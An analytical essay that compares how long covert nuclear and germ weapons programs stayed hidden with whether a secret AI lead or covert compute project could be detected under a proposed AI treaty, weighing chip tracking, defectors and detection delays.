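Four selected failures cannot show how often intelligence agencies are wrong. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied this more systematically in a 2014 article. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, American estimates were too high in nine of the 16 cases.

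Montgomery and Mount attribute the errors mainly to policy, and partly to culture and organisation. They argue that once a government treats a country as an enemy, analysts tend to describe its program as more advanced. Montgomery cited North Korea, because American warnings about secret uranium enrichment there grew stronger in the early 2000s, as relations worsened. He considered the warnings dubious in 2010. That November, North Korea showed American visitors a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was new, so it doesn't prove that the 2002 warnings were accurate, but it makes them look much less like a product of politics.

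Alex Bollfrass of Harvard reached nearly the opposite result in an article for Good Authority. He compared Cold War estimates by several countries' agencies and calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

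The studies partly measure different things. Montgomery and Mount judged the American record on each country's program, whereas Bollfrass scored many separate assessments, so a long run of correct reports that a country had no bomb could outweigh one large mistake. The scoring also favors vague reports. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that West German intelligence reported on India without much analysis and so had little opportunity to be wrong. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's first test came five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but not very useful. The British had also promised six months' warning of an ordinary test but gave none in 1974, though they had added that India could hide preparations for a simple demonstration.

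India's nuclear test in 1974 surprised American analysts, as did its tests in 1998. In 1972 they had estimated a roughly even chance of a test within several years, but their attention then shifted elsewhere.

Such studies can include only programs that somebody has discovered. A state that tried and failed to build a bomb without anyone noticing would not be among the 25, so the count of underestimates is too low by an unknown amount. The overestimates come from treating the ability to make bomb material as a sign that a bomb is coming. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had acquired some of this ability between 1939 and 2012, and only ten of them went on to build weapons. An analyst who expected a bomb from each would have been wrong for about two-thirds of them.

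Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for programs that relied heavily on imports. This is surprising, because imports leave records. His example is Pakistan, whose progress the British and Americans underestimated even though they were watching its chief buyer, A. Q. Khan. Estimates were more accurate under stricter IAEA inspections, although inspectors were checking only declared sites.

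### How long the secrets lasted

Nobody seems to have measured, across a large sample, how long secret facilities stay secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach recorded whether each of 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants was built covertly, but not when outsiders found out. The known cases give only a rough idea, and their starting dates are approximate. The last column lists what revealed each program's nature.

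| Program | Began | Recognised | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons at Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iraq's electromagnetic separation | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, then inspectors |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside |
| Argentina's enrichment plant | 1978 | 1983 | 5 | Its government's announcement |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence services |
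| Nine Amad sites in Iran | By 2003 | 2018 | About 15 | A stolen archive |

Some of these periods depend on how one defines their start or end. The CIA later claimed to have known about Argentina's plant since 1981, although its earlier published assessments do not mention it. Fordow's construction began around 2006, according to Asia Times, but Albright and Burkhard say the Amad Plan had already started the site. Fordow is therefore also one of the nine sites in the last row, since outsiders learned of the plant in 2009 but not of its original purpose until 2018. The table leaves out programs that are still hidden, so typical periods are probably longer than these.

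### What people supplied

Physical evidence contributed to nearly all of these discoveries, but people or stolen records usually supplied the explanation. Pasechnik revealed the purpose of a vaccine institute. The Iraqi defector named a method that analysts had ruled out, so inspectors knew what to look for. The Syrian photographs showed the inside of a building that satellites had already found. In each case the new information led analysts to consider different explanations, which made sense of older traces.

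Human sources are needed most when a program gives off few detectable signs. In The Daily Beast's *Iran's Nuclear Black Box*, an official said Iran could easily hide an enrichment plant in a warehouse in the middle of Tehran, so the United States had to rely more on human sources than on satellites. But in 1998, Jeremiah called American human intelligence "seriously limited" because it had to cover many more countries than during the Cold War.

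Defectors can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who made up a claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. His story was easy to believe because the Soviet Union had hidden a germ weapons program behind Biopreparat's civilian cover. American intelligence officers also had almost no chance to question him directly. British experts, by contrast, could question Pasechnik at length and check his account using the 1991 visits and information from Alibekov after he defected.

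*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that more information about a government's intentions did not alone make estimates more accurate. A government may not have made up its mind yet. For example, an agent in Delhi in 1970 could not have reported a decision to build an arsenal, because India did not make that decision until 1989. Insiders are more useful for learning existing facts, such as what a plant makes.

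A program with many insiders can stay secret for years. If Biopreparat employed an average of only 15,000 people over its first 16 years, they did 240,000 person-years of work before the first senior manager defected. Many of them knew only their own part of the work, and the Soviet Union rarely let people who knew about secret work travel abroad. The manager, Pasechnik, defected during a business trip to buy laboratory equipment.

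## Would a hidden AI lead be exposed?

Biopreparat hid its purpose for 16 years while employing tens of thousands of people. There is a good argument that nobody could hide an AI lead for nearly that long. It has five premises:

1. Getting ahead takes a large amount of compute.
2. Outsiders can see that much compute.
3. They can work out who owns it and what it is for.
4. The amount of compute shows how capable the owner's AI is.
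5. Outsiders learn all of this early enough to respond.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If any of them is false, a leak or a defector may still expose the lead, but nobody can count on that happening.

Which premise is weakest depends on what the owner is hiding. If a state runs a data center that its rivals don't know exists, they have to find it before they can judge anything else about it. A well-known company might instead keep an unreleased model in a building that everyone can see. Its rivals already know about the chips, but they have to find out what those chips have produced.

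### How much compute a lead takes

Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, and experts think a leading model could need millions by 2030. If so, a state trying to get ahead in secret would have to gather far more chips than smugglers are known to have sold to any one buyer.

The main threat to this premise is a much more efficient way of training. Readers raised it in discussing *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for slowing AI development that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in July 2026. One reader thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another argued that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress itself depends on having a lot of compute, but gave no source for the figure.

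The plan also treats compute as a key driver of progress. In one branch of its scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that goes to AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the research compute. A better method that everyone knows about would not close this gap, because the others would use it too. To catch up, the covert project would need methods roughly 200 times as efficient as everyone else's, and it would have to keep them secret.

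But a project can be dangerous without being ahead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some writing to Plan A, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an AI that takes a city-sized data center to train today might later take only university equipment. Anyone could then hide enough chips to train it, and countries could no longer check whether others were keeping an agreement. One reader of the plan thought the amount of compute that leading AI needs should therefore be the plan's main warning sign, not a background assumption.

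The premise seems sound for a state that starts far behind with few chips. It is weaker for a company that already has as much compute as its rivals, because a modest improvement in method could put it ahead.

### What a treaty would still miss

A supplement to *AI 2040* estimates how much compute China could hide under Plan A, a proposed treaty that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can postpone superintelligence but not prevent it. The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

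Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They would trace existing chips through the makers' customer records. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centers that the other's auditors could inspect.

The supplement estimates that China could still gather between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The range is an 80 percent interval, so the estimate leaves a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

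For the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million, a 14-fold difference. The team has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a lot. A reader who quoted their median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents was told that this figure did not yet allow for detection. The scenario's 500,000 is therefore one possible outcome and shouldn't be taken as the team's best estimate.

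The supplement counts a project as hidden until the evidence is "unambiguous". By that standard, Syria's reactor would have counted as hidden until photographs from inside appeared, although American officials had already noticed the building. Someone who only wants to know whether a covert project exists needs less evidence than someone who has to accuse another government of breaking a treaty. A country would therefore be able to hide fewer chips without raising suspicion than the supplement's standard implies.

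The assumption of a working treaty has the opposite effect, because outsiders today have none of the powers it would give them. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was about 3 percent of the world's total, already twice the top of the supplement's range. But those chips would be only about 0.3 percent of the 200 million chips in the scenario, and one reader believed most such chips fail after about five years.

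Alexander writes in his summary of the plan that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so a reader who knows only his summary would mistake a bad case for the expected one. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, estimates that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare. Epoch AI had mapped only 46 percent of the world's AI compute by December 2026. The gap between 46 and 99 percent gives some idea of how much outsiders would gain from owners' declarations, makers' records and the right to inspect.

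In 2025, Baker and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is to verify that nobody is running even a few thousand undeclared chips for several months. The smallest stock in the supplement's range, 200,000 H100-equivalents, is 40 times a cluster of 5,000. A treaty that missed it would fail by Baker and colleagues' standard. The AI Futures Project would still regard the treaty as working, because it expects such a small project to fall far behind the public ones.

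Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the treaty would require more trust than its proponents claim. Both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. For example, a chip could report its rough location by answering coded messages, but its answers would be only as reliable as the protection around its secret key. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a country a reason to keep the agreement.

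### Whether somebody would talk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In response to the objection that countries would cheat, it proposes combining audits of chip suppliers, analysis of satellite images and power use, inspections, and whistleblower reports. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a covert project that spreads its chips across tens of thousands of places, each of which technicians would have to visit. It concludes that nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent.

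That is true, but Biopreparat had far more employees than a covert AI project would need, and its first senior defector came only after roughly 240,000 person-years of work. Suppose a covert AI project employed 5,000 people for ten years, or 50,000 person-years. If its people defected at the same rate, the chance of at least one defection would be

1 − e^(−50,000/240,000) ≈ 19 percent

One defection is very little evidence for estimating a rate. AI researchers may be more likely to defect than Soviet biologists were, because foreign companies want their skills and MIRI's proposed treaty would offer whistleblowers protection and rewards that the biologists never had. China's travel limits on leading AI staff would make defection harder.

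A critic of *AI 2040* thought espionage more than 70 percent likely to uncover a covert project. To reach 70 percent through defectors alone, the people in the 5,000-person example would have to defect at about six times Biopreparat's rate. Espionage has other methods, such as intercepting messages, so 70 percent is not absurd. But the figure doesn't apply to Plan A, because the critic was describing a world that had destroyed its advanced chip factories and much of its existing stock of chips, where almost any large group of AI chips would be suspicious. Under Plan A the world would keep building data centers, and a hidden one would be easier to mistake for an ordinary building.

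The critic also doubted that a government afraid enough of AI to sign such a treaty would cheat on it. Another reader replied that each country would still gain from a slightly better system than the treaty allowed, and that very frightened governments would simply agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. They disagree about the prior odds of cheating, which counting chips cannot settle.

These detection rates determine how reassuring an empty search is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a covert project exists. If a search with a 70 percent chance of exposing the project finds nothing, the observer's estimate falls to about 7 percent. It falls only to about 17 percent if the search had a 19 percent chance of exposing the project.

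According to the plan, other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents eventually, though this judgment is less certain than other parts of the scenario. This is consistent with the plan's estimate of what China could gather, because a government might collect chips successfully before the deal and still have to keep thousands of people quiet afterwards.

### Owners and purposes

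When purchase records do name a buyer, the quantities tend to be small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of them have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. The records are good evidence of who has the chips but much weaker evidence of what the chips are for, because a university with military contracts also does ordinary research. In either case, 56 chips could not train a leading model.

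The purpose of a large site is harder to establish, even when everyone knows the owner. Kokotajlo has suggested that governments limit how companies divide their compute, for example to 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research. Outsiders can't check that division from a satellite image. A company with a million H100-equivalents could raise its research share from 20 to 60 percent without adding any chillers. Research would gain 400,000 H100-equivalents, about five times the compute that Epoch AI estimated was operating at Horinger.

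A company still has to serve its customers, so a move that large might lead to slower service, higher prices or renting capacity elsewhere. Rivals who buy the company's products could notice those effects, though a surge in customers would also cause them.

If someone finds a large AI data center that a government has concealed in breach of a treaty, the concealment is some evidence of the government's purpose. Before any treaty exists, though, a company or government may keep quiet about a site for ordinary commercial reasons, as Amazon and its customers do.

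### The same building with a better model

Compute is a rough guide to capability because companies with few chips can't train the largest models. It is a poor guide among the companies that can. Google, for example, had vast amounts of compute in 2026 and still fell behind its American rivals by August.

If two companies each have a million H100-equivalents and one finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, that company now has the equivalent of two million for training. It would have needed another data center nearly the size of Colossus 2 to gain as much by building, and its rivals would have seen the construction. The new method doesn't change the company's power bill, chillers or number of chips.

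A hidden AI lead may be short, because researchers who change employers take their methods with them, though not the chips. It is unclear how short, because outsiders can't time a lead they don't know about.

Outsiders learned about unreleased AI models in 2026 through a break-in, an exposed draft and announcements by their owners, not by observing buildings.

Kokotajlo worries about a gap between what AI companies have and what the public has or understands. He thinks companies are automating their own research before other jobs, so the public would see the most important uses of a new model last. Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects to much of the plan but supports its aim of limiting the gap between internal and public models.

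A drawback of publishing the research is that a covert project could read it too. If the results had been published, Flerov could have read them instead of only guessing that they were missing. The AI Futures Project accepts that covert projects would get the methods but mostly not the chips. Partly for this reason, it wants public AI to improve mainly through more compute and only slowly through better algorithms.

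Even if a treaty located every chip, unreleased models would stay hidden unless inspectors could also examine what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check whether declared uses are accurate and test the resulting models. One reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that the plan sets a target for verifying compute, 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have accounted for 99.9 percent of it, but no comparable figure for detecting disguised research. The compute target depends on equipment that nobody has yet built at this scale, but it shows that people can describe the task of counting chips much more precisely than the task of recognising a better idea.

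### Four traces and one growing company

An observer who can't see the model might try to combine weaker signs. Suppose a company has bought many chips, drawn more power, hired more researchers and published less. With the invented numbers used earlier, the starting odds are 1 to 19 and each sign has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2).

If the traces are independent, the observer multiplies the ratios:

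1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256/19

These odds correspond to a probability of about 93 percent. But a company with no hidden lead would also buy chips, use power and hire people as it grew, and it might publish less because its researchers were busy with products. If the four traces always appear together because growth explains them all, the last three add no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 19.

| Traces found | Belief if independent | Belief if all share one cause |
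|---|---|---|
| None yet considered | 5% | 5% |
| One | 17% | 17% |
| Two | 46% | 17% |
| Three | 77% | 17% |
| Four | 93% | 17% |

Real traces fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a little shared causation brings the result close to the right-hand column. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have a hidden lead, and each of them still shows each trace with probability 0.8, independently of the other traces. Of the other 950, one in ten is growing fast and shows each trace with probability 0.9. The rest show each trace only about 12 percent of the time, so the average for companies without a lead is still 0.2.

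About 20 of the 50 companies with a lead would show all four traces. About 62 of the 95 fast-growing companies without a lead would too, but almost none of the others would. The chance that a company showing all four traces has a hidden lead is therefore only about 25 percent. Together the traces have a likelihood ratio of about 6, although multiplying their individual ratios as if the traces were independent gives 256.

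A ratio of 4 is also generous for some of these traces, especially silence. If silence has the earlier ratio of 1.06 and the other three keep a ratio of 4, the traces would raise belief to 78 percent instead of 93, still assuming they are independent.

More signs of growth would not help this observer, who would do better to look for evidence that growth does not explain. Suppose a former employee gives a detailed account of a model far better than anything on sale, and such an account is ten times as likely if the lead exists, whether or not the company is growing. This account would shift the odds more than the chips, power, hiring and silence combined, raising them from 4:19 to 40:19, a probability of about 68 percent, even if growth caused all four of those earlier traces.

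Signs of an undeclared site can also share an innocent cause, though the causes differ. A new substation, a row of chillers and a large building could all belong to an ordinary factory or a commercial data center. Customs records of AI chips that never reached their stated destination are more independent of these signs, because building a factory would not explain the missing chips.

### Finding out in time

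Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. If outsiders take some number of months to learn about a model, the best models will by then have improved by a factor of

2^(delay in months ÷ 4)

The table applies this to some delays from 2026 and one older case.

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
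|---|---|---|
| 13 days | From the start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's announcement | 1.1 times |
| 6 weeks | Minimum internal use of Claude Mythos before Anthropic announced it | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | From the Medicare breach to the Australian prime minister's office learning of it | 1.7 times |
| 15 months | Construction of the first phase of the Galaxy Campus at Ulanqab | 13 times |
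| 3 years | Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant | 512 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last through nine more doublings. It does show that a delay that nuclear inspectors might consider short would make a description of an AI system useless. By contrast, finding a uranium plant after three years would still be useful, because its output would still matter.

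For an unreleased model, the delays in discovery and response are about as long as the lead. On Anthropic's trend, a company four months ahead of its rivals has a model that can handle tasks twice as long as theirs. If outsiders need three months to discover this and another month to respond, the rivals will by then have caught up to where the leader was. The leader's task length may have doubled again in that time, so outsiders would be responding to a model that the leader no longer considered its best.

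The trend might also speed up. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The first company to do this would presumably improve faster than the public trend, so a three-month delay in noticing would leave its rivals further behind than the table shows.

A covert project at an undeclared site gives observers more time because it has far fewer chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. A reader asked why it would take so long when the leading public projects had been about a year from superintelligence at the start of the deal. The answer was that the covert project would be short of compute, and that rules would slow the public research it could copy.

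Outsiders recognised four of the six hidden weapons programs and enrichment plants within ten years, which suggests how often a hidden AI project would be exposed in that time. Iraq's electromagnetic separation program, one of the four, would have left only a year to react. If better methods cut the time the AI project needed from ten years to five, only Fordow would have come to light with time left to react, and Argentina's plant would have surfaced just as time ran out. The six cases include only programs that eventually surfaced, so the real odds of exposure within a decade are worse than four in six.

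Governments also need time to act. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor within months of seeing inside it, but the target was one building and Israel didn't need another government's agreement. A treaty partner would have to decide whether its evidence was strong enough to justify breaking the deal, and Friedman's point about rules for judging evidence applies most strongly to that decision.

According to the plan, detection should improve as the deal continues. In its scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and to AI that can check a company's records without revealing its secrets. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds if the world pauses at AI on the level of the best human experts. If they don't work, the governments would still depend on auditors, satellite images and people willing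 to talk.
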